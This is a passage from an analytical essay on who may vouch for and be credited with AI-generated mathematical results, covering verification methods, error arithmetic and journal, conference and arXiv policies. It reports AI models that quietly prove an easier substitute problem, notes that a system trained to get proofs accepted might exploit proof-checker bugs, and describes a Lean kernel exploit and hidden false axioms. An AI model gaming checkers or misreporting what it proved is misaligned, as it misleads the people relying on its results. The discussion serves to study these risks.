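Under Schuklenk's proposal, a journal can have someone to answer for a paper without first deciding who its author is, which removes one of the main reasons for putting a verifier on the byline. But a warrant is reliable only if the signer has read the paper carefully, and someone who can submit three manuscripts a week could sign a warrant for each without doing so. Sanctions will deter such people only if somebody catches the errors. Schuklenk also leaves the question of credit to committees that know less about the paper than its editor does.

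*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) gives AI-assisted peer review as an example of "responsibility without ownership". A reviewer answers for a report whose judgments may have come partly from a machine. A verifier who has really read the proof is better placed than that reviewer, because the judgment that the theorem is correct is entirely her own, even though the theorem isn't.

If the proof later turns out to be wrong, readers will blame the mathematician who checked it for careless reading, not for a bad idea. That blame will match the work she did, and credit could too. But the alphabetical byline used in mathematics can't show that she checked the proof rather than devised it. Readers will credit her with the theorem if she is listed, and they may never learn that anyone checked it if she isn't.

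## Checking: what a human must have done to vouch for a result

Whether a verifier deserves blame for passing a wrong proof depends on how carefully she was supposed to read, which the label "human verified" doesn't specify. Lazić complained that some people who use the label were not qualified to check the papers they put it on, and even competent mathematicians can mean different things by it. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, recall that a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent author. He suspected that an AI system had generated all of it. A note at the end disclosed AI help, but it was too vague to show whether the author had gone through the argument line by line. The reviewer had no particular reason to think the paper was wrong. But readers used to presume that whoever signed a proof had worked through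 it, and Hadari and Koberda think AI has undermined that presumption.

### Kinds of checking

The table lists checks for proofs first, from the weakest to the strongest, and then checks for experiments in the same order.

| Check | What the person does | Errors it usually catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skimming | Reads the abstract, the main claim and a few passages | Claims that contradict known results, obvious nonsense | A wrong step inside a plausible argument |
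| Asking a second AI | Gives the paper to another model and reads its report | Slips in calculation, missing cases, references that don't exist | Mistakes that both models tend to make |
| Reading every step | Follows the argument until she could explain and defend each part | Gaps, misapplied theorems, hidden assumptions | Slips she overlooks when tired, errors in the papers cited |
| Formal verification plus a human check of the statement | Has a program check every inference, and confirms that the formal theorem and its definitions match the paper | Any wrong inference in the formalised part | Whatever nobody formalised, missing citations, rare bugs in the checking program |
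| Rerunning the code | Runs the paper's own programs on its own data | Numbers that the code doesn't produce | A bug that gives the same wrong number every time |
| Inspecting the raw data | Compares the original records with the paper's summary | Invented, duplicated or mislabelled records, unexplained exclusions | Genuine records of a badly designed experiment |
| Repeating the experiment | Collects new data by the same method | Chance findings, effects peculiar to one laboratory | A flaw in the design, which the repeat copies |

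The proof checks are ordered by how reliably they keep out false theorems, not by how much the checker learns. Someone can compare a formal statement with a paper's main theorem in an afternoon without learning why the theorem is true. Reading every step takes far longer and is less reliable, but afterwards the reader can answer questions about the argument, so it comes closer to what Mirończuk calls authorial warrant.

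Asking a second AI about a proof takes little effort, and it is most useful to people who can judge the reply. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, had an AI system read the proofs for 38 of the problems that OpenAI said its model had solved in October, pick out the new ideas and compare them with earlier work. A later review corrected some of the theorem statements, hypotheses and counts. Xie warns that none of this verifies the proofs. A prompter who can't follow the mathematics could get a similar report from a model but couldn't tell which parts needed correcting.

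An AI's text may also be harder to read carefully than a colleague's. A weak step in a human draft is often easy to spot because the writing around it gets vague. According to OpenAI, Tao has warned that AI can produce arguments that look polished but hide the weak step.

Rerunning a machine-learning paper's code may reproduce its accuracy figure exactly even if some of the test questions were also in the training data. The checker would have to inspect the data to notice. A mathematician can verify a machine's proof at her desk. In a laboratory science, the strongest check is to repeat the experiment, which may take as much time and money as doing it the first time. A biologist who only reads a machine's analysis has to trust whoever, or whatever, collected the measurements.

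### How much a check is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 proofs, of which 200 are wrong. A checker reads them all, catches 70% of the wrong ones and never rejects a correct one. She passes 800 correct proofs and 60 wrong ones, so the chance that a passed proof is wrong is 60 in 860, or about 7%.

In general, if a share p of the results is wrong and the checker catches a share d of the wrong ones, the chance that a passed result is wrong is

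p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Here p is 0.2 and d is 0.7. A second checker, equally good and independent of the first, catches 70% of the 60 remaining errors, leaving 18 wrong proofs among 818, or about 2%. In general, the odds that an unchecked result is wrong are p to 1 − p, and each independent checker multiplies those odds by 1 − d.

The formula assumes that checkers never reject a correct proof. If the first checker also rejected one correct proof in ten, the chance of error among the proofs she passed would rise to nearly 8%. The assumption that the two checkers are independent matters much more. It means that the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error.

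Suppose instead that 40 of the 200 wrong proofs contain a mistake that nobody with the usual training would notice, and that each checker catches seven-eighths of the other 160. Each still catches 140 of the 200, so d is still 0.7. But after two checkers, about 42 wrong proofs remain, and the chance of error is 5% instead of 2%. A hundred more checkers would not bring it below 4.8%.

Two checkers can miss the same error for ordinary reasons. Two specialists may have learned the same slightly false version of a standard lemma from the same textbook. Both may rely on a published theorem that is wrong, or ask the same AI model to explain the hard part. The second checker may also read less carefully because she knows the first approved the paper. Two AI models may make the same mistakes because they were trained on much of the same text. People who want independent checks should therefore choose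 checkers with different backgrounds and avoid telling the second checker what the first concluded.

How much a verifier contributes also depends on p. If a better system got only 2% of its proofs wrong, its unchecked output would be about as reliable as the first system's output after two independent checkers. One checker would reduce the error rate to 0.6%. She would read a thousand proofs, like the checker in the first example, but catch 14 errors instead of 140. So a claim to credit based on making a result reliable gets weaker as the machines improve, even though the reading takes just as long.

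Real values of p vary with the model and the problems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at First Proof, ten research problems written by experts, and noted that correctness in such specialised areas is hard to establish without expert review. According to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*, experts thought that at least five attempts were probably correct. Experts now consider another attempt wrong, though it had first passed as correct.

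### The September 2026 recommendations

Mathematicians have tried to write down what the person behind a paper should have done. The most detailed attempt is *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (September 29, 2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had asked some mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, and the mathematicians set up this independent group instead. Its nine members, who include Gowers, are unpaid and have no decision-making power at any company. The group asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies.

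According to AGMAI, one of the most important norms in mathematics is that a paper's authors understand its argument, "have verified its correctness themselves" and take full responsibility for the content. Understanding and verifying are separate demands. A person can run a formal proof through Lean and know that the theorem holds, yet may not understand the argument. Someone who grasps the main idea but skips the technical lemmas more or less understands the argument but hasn't verified it.

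The group then recommends two ways of releasing results. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and is responsible for it, the usual customs apply. The mathematician posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, including the people who prompted the system, the AI company that produced it should do the following when it releases the result:

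- Search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found them independently.
- Have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
- Deposit the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
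- Formalise the proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalised.
- Explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

The company should also help pay for the work of understanding the results, though independent nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money. AGMAI would prefer that companies not test advanced problems on models outsiders can't use.

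The list for results that nobody understands has no item about a human author. It requires the model's name and puts the duties on the company. So AGMAI doesn't try to make the person who typed the prompt an author, and a verifier who understands the whole argument can use the ordinary route for the paper. The spanning-tree paper qualifies for that route if Khanna, Putterman and Song checked as carefully as they say. In practice it may be hard to tell which route applies, since only the mathematician knows how well she understands the proof, but the talks give colleagues a chance to find out.

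A week later, on October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, and it did follow some of it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had been tried on about 4,000 problems, so readers know that it failed on most of them. But they also found that OpenAI had published the prompts for only ten of the proofs. The company put the papers in its own GitHub repository and said that it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives.

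### DeMillo and Lipton against machine-checked proof

The October release revived a 1979 argument by the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis that a proof is part of a social process. In their account, a mathematician publishes an argument, colleagues read and criticise it, someone simplifies it, others use it in their own work, and after enough of this the community believes the theorem. They were arguing against people who hoped to prove computer programs correct by formal methods.

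DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply the same argument to the 722 manuscripts, which they call industrial pollution of mathematics. A company can now produce arguments at almost no cost, while the human attention needed to assess them is as scarce as ever. They argue that posting the papers on GitHub obliges nobody to read them. They also argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read transmits only one bit of information, verified or not verified, and doesn't function as a proof. Their three more specific objections concern specification, regress and utility.

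**Specification.** Before a program can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem into formal language, and the translation may be wrong. DeMillo and Lipton point to Euler's formula from 1750, which says that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, always equals 2. Euler had in mind solids without holes, but for a solid shaped like a picture frame the total is 0. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples to settle on a definition that made the formula true. A formal proof that used the wrong definition could be free of errors and still not prove the intended theorem.

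Machines do make such mistakes. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026), a message to a mailing list on system safety, describes models that replace a problem with an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, mentions a paper from Meta in May that claimed to formalise 26 textbooks and was "riddled with errors". Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

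Still, checking the statement usually takes far less work than checking the proof. Leech and colleagues give the example of a 199-page paper in the release that restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. For OpenAI's ten results of August, a file lists the twelve main theorems and the axioms each uses, so a reader checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. When Alpöge and Claude released their 17 million lines of Lean on the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean project and the Mathlib Initiative took one day to certify that the code proved the standard statement, according to Hadari and Koberda. Statements built on newer or less common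 definitions will take longer to check, since someone has to read those definitions too.

A formal proof may also cover only part of a paper. Xie labelled 19 of the 38 surveyed results as having a Lean proof of the headline theorem, and five more as having one only for a companion result. One paper claims two versions of the Mahler conjecture, a question about the volumes of convex bodies, but the Lean proof covers only the symmetric version. Estimates of the total also vary. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%, Quanta Magazine at about a third, and DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers, which would be 22% of the manuscripts. Readers of a paper that comes with Lean code still have to check what the code proves.

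A program that checks proofs is itself software that somebody has to trust. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that reading a program's source code is not enough to justify trusting it, because the tools that turn the code into a running program could be corrupt.

Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, a small program that checks each step of a proof. On July 28, 2026, Lean's developers (2026) fixed a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. Ramana Kumar had discovered the bug and produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, as the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson recounts in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on his blog, Machine Logic. Nanoda had a different bug, and a single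 proof could exploit both.

The release notes for Lean describe another case, in which the kernel and nanoda both accepted a false proof that depended on a flaw they shared. A third checker, lean4lean, probably doesn't have it. Running two checkers with the same flaw gives no extra protection against that flaw, just as with the two specialists who had the same wrong lemma. The notes also list bugs that get past Comparator, a tool for testing whether a submitted proof establishes exactly the intended theorem, unless the user also runs an external checker.

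DeMillo and Lipton count the Collatz episode among the invalid proofs generated by AI, but Paulson names Kumar as the person responsible, and the developers describe an attack by someone who wants to deceive the kernel. The episode is therefore weaker evidence about accidental errors, since an honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to hit exactly the flaw in the checker that would hide it. It matters for machines trained to get proofs accepted, because such a system might find a bug in the checker more easily than a proof of the theorem. DeMillo and Lipton also cite a report by Juliet Meza on ways to smuggle false axioms past Lean's audits, whose title says that AI proof reviewers "(mostly) miss them".

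Defenders of formal proof accept that the software is imperfect. Paulson writes that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which he created, and that someone may find another tomorrow. Lean's developers responded by promising more testing and more independently written checkers. By the earlier calculation, this is a reasonable answer as long as the checkers really are independent. It also helps that a program's bugs, unlike a referee's fatigue, can be fixed for everyone at once, after which anyone can run the old proofs again.

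DeMillo and Lipton also cite OpenAI's withdrawal of several manuscripts as a sign that the automated process is fragile. They say the company acted quietly, but Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the withdrawals and gave the reason, a sign error that invalidated one paper and a construction on which two others depended. Formal verification is very good at catching sign errors, so unless the three papers had passed Lean, the episode is an argument for formalising more of the release. It does support DeMillo and Lipton's worry about errors spreading from one unread paper to the next. One of the most important results in the release, the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers in the release. Nobody had confirmed either of them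 when Leech and colleagues wrote.

**Utility.** Even if the translation is right and the checker works, DeMillo and Lipton ask what use an unreadable proof is. Mathematicians value a proof for the methods they can use elsewhere, and DeMillo and Lipton put a manuscript's value at effectively zero if a graduate student can't learn anything from it.

Within weeks of the release, people had begun to build on it. Xie extracted a lemma from a paper about the limits of logic circuits with three layers of gates, and reports using it to extend the result to circuits of any fixed depth. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the paper on the zeta function within days. But these successes don't fully answer the objection, since Xie relied on an AI system for the first reading. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians could use the ideas in all 372 results to do new things, some of them practical,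 once they understood them. He takes that as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre. He agrees with DeMillo and Lipton about why understanding matters, but disagrees with them about whether a correct proof that nobody understands yet is worth having.

DeMillo and Lipton propose that a company that has solved an important problem should submit an abstract for a talk to the American Mathematical Society, which accepts nearly any reasonable abstract for its meetings. The company should send someone who can explain the result, defend its definitions and answer questions from the floor. One good theorem would be enough. This is a demanding test of the speaker but hardly tests the theorem, since a speaker can explain a correct result badly. Testing the speaker may be more useful, though, when that person wants to be named as a verifier.

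### What the social process misses

The social process has an imperfect record too. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. Mathematicians had to rely largely on his word until a computer verified it in November 2026. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine writes that no human had fully understood it. When the start-up Axiom Math formalised it that autumn, it reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

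Those papers had authors, and most presumably had referees, who together overlooked dozens of errors. The community was still right about the theorem, so the figure supports both sides. Defenders of the social process can say that it is good at noticing which errors matter. Defenders of formal proof can answer that until 2026 nobody could be certain that all the errors were minor.

Some mathematicians have turned to formal proof because they didn't trust the social process to check their own work. A Computational Complexity review of a book on the history of Lean mentions Hales, who wanted to convince the world of his proof of the Kepler conjecture, and Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself. Scholze asked Lean's users for help in 2021, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Both men understood their own arguments better than anyone else, but still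 thought a computer could add something.

Formalising a proof used to be too slow for most papers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of the unit distance disproof, which was 18 pages long in the original and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it needed a deep theorem that nobody had formalised. But formalisation is quickly getting faster. According to Quanta Magazine, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and by November the company said it could do it in 30 hours.

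DeMillo and Lipton say they don't want to outlaw Lean proofs, and few defenders of formal proof think it can replace explanation. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), written after 32 mathematicians met in October, recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide the libraries it depends on. According to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), the Leiden Declaration likewise asks authors to supply formalisations where feasible and appropriate. The same paper says that turning raw formal code into something others can reuse in Mathlib is still almost entirely human work.

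The disagreement is partly about the word "proof". Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Mathematicians liked to boast that this definition made their subject absolutely certain, but as far as Nesterov knows, none of them ever submitted an article that followed it strictly. They wrote for human readers and trusted that someone could fill in the formal steps. AI systems have begun to fill in those steps, which leaves whoever vouches for the paper to make sure that human readers can understand the proof.

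### How well people check

The clearest evidence of a failure in human checking comes from machine learning. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* on an analysis by GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references. GPTZero examined more than 4,000 papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025 and found citations that an AI had apparently made up in at least 53 of them. Some cited papers that don't exist, others changed a real paper's title or added authors, and one listed "John Smith" and "Jane Doe".

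At least three reviewers had read each of these papers, and NeurIPS had told reviewers that year to flag invented material. The papers' authors had also let the citations through. By the earlier formula, three independent checkers who each caught 70% of errors would together miss fewer than 3%. But if each reviewer assumes that the authors checked the references and so doesn't look them up, d is zero for this kind of error, and ten reviewers would do no better than one.

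GPTZero has an interest in finding a problem because it sells the remedy, and another machine-learning conference, ICLR, had already hired it to check submissions. But a member of its staff confirmed every citation the software flagged, and anyone can easily look up whether a paper exists. NeurIPS replied that the affected papers, about 1% of the total, are not necessarily wrong. That is true, since an author might have asked a chatbot to format a half-remembered reference and got a garbled one back. An invented reference is evidence that nobody checked the reference list, but only weak evidence about whether anybody checked the experiments. The count also leaves out real papers that don't support the claims authors cite them for, which only a careful reader would notice.

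A formal proof doesn't ensure proper credit either. Lean had already verified the sphere-packing proof when Miller complained to Scientific American that it used his argument without credit.

How often people catch a machine's mistakes probably depends a lot on how much they care about the result. OpenAI withdrew the three papers with the sign error within a day of a release that mathematicians everywhere were discussing, and by October 10 it had repaired 14 more. Nobody can read all 722 manuscripts that closely, and a wrong lemma in one of the less famous ones could last for years. We can't estimate d from these cases because nobody knows how many errors the checkers missed. To measure it, someone would have to plant known errors in machine-written papers and count how many the readers find.

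## What journals, conferences and preprint archives require

Journals regulate who may be listed as an author, but they don't measure how well those people have checked the paper. Most journal rules on AI date from early 2023, when editors found a chatbot listed as an author on a handful of papers.

### The bans of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by mid-January at least four papers and preprints listed it as an author. One was an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* by Siobhan O'Connor and ChatGPT. Another was a study of how well it did on the US medical licensing exams. On January 24, 2023, *Nature* announced that its publisher's journals would not accept a language model as an author, and that researchers who used one had to document its use. Two days later Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, went further and banned text, figures and images produced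 by AI.

arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, reached the same view on authorship within days. infoDOCKET's *AI* (2023) reproduces its reasons, which are that a program can't take responsibility for a paper and can't agree to arXiv's terms and conditions. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, barred AI-generated text from its 2023 papers unless the text was part of an experiment.

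*Science* lifted its ban on AI-written text in November 2023, on condition that authors disclose what they used, and ICML dropped its ban for the 2024 conference. The ban on AI authors remained. *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) lists 16 publishers and professional bodies that required authors to declare AI-written text. All but two of them, the publisher PLOS and the engineers' society IEEE, had also declared that an AI system can't be an author.

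Editors had an easy decision in early 2023 because the humans had chosen the question and done the research, so they still qualified as authors without ChatGPT. O'Connor's journal issued a correction that removed the chatbot from the byline, and *PLOS Digital Health* published the study of the medical exams in February with only humans listed. By contrast, without 6.2 Astra, the spanning-tree algorithm would be credited only to three researchers who say they contributed few of the ideas. The 2023 rules were a response to papers that listed a chatbot as an extra author, and editors didn't have to consider a paper that might have no author left once the AI was removed.

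### Medical and general journals

ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, part of the section the committee added in January 2026, holds humans responsible for any submitted material that involved AI. Under it, authors should "carefully review and edit" what the AI generates, which may be wrong, incomplete or biased. They must also be able to assert that the paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-produced text and images. Stephen Miller's complaint about the sphere-packing proof shows how hard it can be to make that assertion.

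ICMJE now expects authors to check a machine's output, but it hasn't made checking a way to become an author. Someone who only checked must still meet the older test of a substantial contribution. If she fails it and the machine did everything else, the paper has no author, and ICMJE has no procedure for such a paper.

Two smaller provisions affect people who build on machine-generated results. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* bars authors from listing or citing AI as an author, and ICMJE doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* has the same citation rule, and the Royal Society publishes mathematics as well as medicine and biology. Suppose a mathematician writing for one of its journals uses the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, whose byline credits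 Claude. She can't cite Claude as the author, so she will probably cite Anthropic, even though the company didn't sign it.

The Royal Society explains its ban on AI authors by saying that authorship involves responsibilities only a human can bear and tasks only a human can do. Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, uses the same reasoning. The claim about responsibilities still holds, for the reasons COPE and the bioethics editors gave, but the one about tasks, plausible in 2023, is now false for some papers, because an AI found their main idea and finding it is surely one of an author's tasks. The Royal Society also makes the submitting authors responsible for ensuring that everyone listed qualifies for authorship, and its journals may ask for the prompts and outputs. An editor could learn a good deal from these about who did what, though not how carefully anybody read the outputs.

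The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, revised its AI guidance in August 2026 to cover more uses and explain why some are prohibited. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the network also reaffirmed that authors must be responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit.

McNutt and colleagues' definition of authorship, used by PLOS and the Nature Portfolio journals, has the most favourable wording for a verifier. It requires at least one contribution from a list that includes designing the work, analysing data, writing software for the work, and having "drafted the work or substantively revised it". ICMJE requires both a substantial contribution to the research and a part in writing or critically reviewing the paper. Under the McNutt definition, authors must also approve the submitted version, be personally accountable for their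 own contributions, and agree to help get questions about any other part investigated.

Under that definition, a mathematician who rewrites a machine's proof so that people can follow it has substantively revised the work and can be listed as an author, but one who reads the same proof for three weeks and finds nothing to change can't. Lazić complained that people treat polishing a machine's text as enough to make them authors, and the definition comes close to allowing this, depending on how much polishing counts as "substantive". It also rewards the wrong thing in one respect, because the second mathematician may have read the proof more carefully than the first and is excluded only because the machine wrote it clearly.

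### ACM and the creators of a work

ACM has the strictest rules for a verifier. ACM (2023) requires each author to be an identifiable human, make a substantial intellectual contribution and take full responsibility. It also requires everyone on the byline to certify that the listed authors are "the creators of the Work", and its policy draws on COPE's idea that an author creates or originates something. A person who received a finished proof and confirmed it would have to certify something false to be listed as an author.

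At some point after 2023 ACM tightened the second criterion. It originally required "substantial intellectual contributions", but the version that Harris copied onto Silicon Reckoner in August 2026 requires contributions that are "substantial and demonstrable". A researcher can demonstrate a contribution with saved drafts or the record of a long exchange with a model, but someone who read and agreed without leaving a record has very little to show.

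ACM also bars collective authorship, so it couldn't accept a paper signed "OpenAI" or one signed "ATLAS Collaboration", the precedent Fortnow used to defend OpenAI's byline. Harris pointed out the need to name people, but that wouldn't be enough for OpenAI's ten August results if, as the company says, its system generated the arguments. No employee could then honestly certify that they created the work, so ACM couldn't publish those papers under any byline.

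Khanna, Putterman and Song have a better case. ACM asks for a contribution to "some components" of the work, and simplifying a hard argument may well be one. But according to ACM's *Frequently Asked Questions*, authors may use generative AI if what is intellectually new in the paper as a whole comes from them and not mainly from the tool. That condition seems meant to exclude a paper whose main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The answer predates ACM's latest revision, so an editor might not apply it. ACM publishes the proceedings of STOC, one of the two main conferences in theoretical computer science, so the question is likely to come up.

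The revision changed what ACM expects authors to disclose and made the penalties explicit. SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of an ACM conference on computing education, quotes the new text, which holds all named authors accountable for any problematic content, whatever its source. ACM may reject the whole submission and impose additional penalties if it finds the problem before publication, and may retract the whole paper if it finds the problem later.

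In the same passage, ACM lists "testing, validating results" among the ways of using AI to conduct research, alongside designing experiments and analysing data. ACM therefore treats checking as research when a machine does it, and a human checker could reasonably ask why her checking doesn't count as research too. ACM might answer, as laboratory technicians have long been told, that not everyone who does research on a paper creates it.

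### Mathematics

Mathematicians have fewer written rules about this, although most of the disputed papers are theirs. The American Mathematical Society uses COPE's wording on AI but doesn't define the "significant" contribution it requires of an author. An editor at one of its journals could therefore accept or refuse a verifier as an author without breaking any rule.

The IMU's Committee on Publishing endorsed the Leiden Declaration, which assigns credit and responsibility to humans, but the IMU can't require journals to follow it. An editor who took the Declaration as policy would reject a paper that named Claude as its author, but would still have to decide whether the person who checked the paper could be named instead, because the Declaration addresses people who are already authors.

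In practice, editors have usually trusted the people who submit a paper to know who its authors are. Mathematicians rarely argued about authorship when the candidates were two colleagues who had discussed the work for a year.

### Machine-learning conferences

A machine-learning conference receives thousands of papers within a few days. Its organisers can't check who did what on each one, so their rules mostly require a human to be accountable for the paper.

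In its 2025 guidance, NeurIPS said researchers couldn't list a language model as an author because "Only humans are eligible to be authors". Authors are fully responsible for the text, figures and methods, whatever tools they used, and must make sure that every work they cite exists. NeurIPS (2026) kept that responsibility and mentions AI agents as well as language models. Authors must describe an important or unusual use of an agent in their methodology, but needn't mention spell checking or basic help with code.

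These clauses require an author to be human and willing to answer for the paper, but not to have done any particular share of the work. A researcher who let an agent run a whole project could satisfy them by verifying its code, data and references, or by merely claiming to have done so. ICLR's policies for 2026 are similar. ICLR requires authors to disclose any use of a language model, holds them ultimately responsible, and can reject a paper without review if they break the rules.

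NeurIPS applied a different rule to position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a result. In 2026 it required them to be substantially human-written, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar changes. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) explains that AI-written text is often slick but can stray far from what its authors meant, and that machine-written submissions put the review system at acute risk. Under this rule, a philosopher who endorses every sentence of a machine's essay, like the imaginary Professor Jones, can't submit it, however carefully she has checked it.

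*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) draws on guidelines for machine-generated ideas written by the chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2023 conference. The chairs advised researchers to acknowledge a model, and look for an earlier source, when they develop an idea from it that would have earned a human colleague thanks or co-authorship. A model that supplies both the idea and the text has done a co-author's work but can't be a co-author. The chairs discouraged papers produced this way, and told anyone who submitted one to persuade the reviewers that it should be allowed and that its content was correct, original and properly cited.

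That puts the burden of proof on the human, who has to make her case largely by reporting what she verified. It is the closest any of these bodies has come to a procedure for papers that a machine produced and a person checked. According to Intology, the Zochi paper that ACL accepted in 2025 was one of these.

### arXiv: anyone may sign, and every signer answers for everything

People began arguing about most of the papers in this dispute before the papers reached a journal editor. Many researchers first read such work on arXiv, which has no test of contribution comparable to ICMJE's or ACM's. arXiv tells authors to report significant use of AI language tools and not to list the tools as authors. Each person who signs a paper takes full responsibility for all its contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". A submission must be the author's original work, or the submitter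 must at least have the legal authority to license it.

A verifier can therefore sign a paper on arXiv as an author. She more or less has to if a machine produced the proof and nobody else is willing to take responsibility for it, because arXiv doesn't accept machines as authors. Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem could not be posted there under its present byline.

Since May 2026, arXiv has suspended authors for a year if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model had generated. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the penalty on X, arguing that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper" (posts reproduced in FlowingData, 2026). Invented references count as evidence, as do remarks the model addressed to its user, such as an offer to make changes to a summary or a reminder to fill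 in the real numbers from an experiment. The Next Web reports that a single offence is enough, that a section chair has to confirm it, and that authors can appeal.

Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that a program flags suspect papers and that readers can report those it misses. Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year is up. In some cases arXiv will then accept only papers that have passed peer review at a reputable journal or conference, typically until the author has submitted three. Sigurðsson presents this as consistent enforcement of old standards, not a new rule.

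arXiv typically holds all the co-authors of a paper jointly responsible. Suppose one person prompts a system for a proof and lets it compile the bibliography, and a mathematician joins the paper to verify the proof. She reads every line of the argument and never looks at the references. If two of them don't exist, both people can lose access to arXiv for a year, although she did her part well. Verifiers have good reason to check the bibliography as well as the proof, or to keep their names off the byline and publish their check separately, as Go Check Yourself did.

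Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed. arXiv treats adding someone without their knowledge as serious misconduct that it would generally refer to their university. If one member of a large physics collaboration posted a bad paper, arXiv would ask the collaboration to find that person and impose the main sanction, rather than suspend thousands of physicists. Sigurðsson says that in several cases members have posted papers without internal clearance, or outsiders have added a collaboration's name without telling it.

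arXiv has also restricted how much anyone can post. A little under a year before October 2026 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, as Gault (2026) recounts for the news site 404 Media. In January 2026 it began to require an endorsement from an established author before newcomers could post, where an academic email address had previously been enough. On October 1 it limited each person to two new submissions a month and three active ones at a time.

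*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives the numbers behind the cap. Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. arXiv's moderators are volunteers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what good practice now is.

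A cap of two papers a month rarely constrains a verifier who takes three weeks to check a proof, but it is a tight limit for someone who posts whatever a model produces. At that rate, one person at OpenAI would have needed just over 30 years to post all 722 manuscripts from the October release on arXiv. The cap is crude, since it treats a careful author of three short papers the same as a careless author of three bad ones, but it roughly matches the pace of someone who reads the papers they post.

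The author cap hasn't reduced total submissions to arXiv so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October. That is about 1,350 a day, almost the same rate as in September. One month is too short to judge the policy, but the figures suggest that most of the growth comes from many people each posting a little more than before, which a limit on the most prolific won't do much to change.

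### Agents4Science and its AI first authors

James Zou of Stanford University and his colleagues organised Agents4Science, a conference that met online on October 22, 2025. It required an AI system as the first author of every paper, with humans as co-authors in supporting roles. AI systems also reviewed the submissions, and human experts looked at the strongest ones. The conference received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48.

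Authors filled in a form that divided the research into developing the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They graded each part on a four-point scale, from almost entirely human to almost entirely AI. Readers learn much more from this than from a byline. But the form had no part for checking, so a person who had only verified the paper would have appeared to have done almost nothing.

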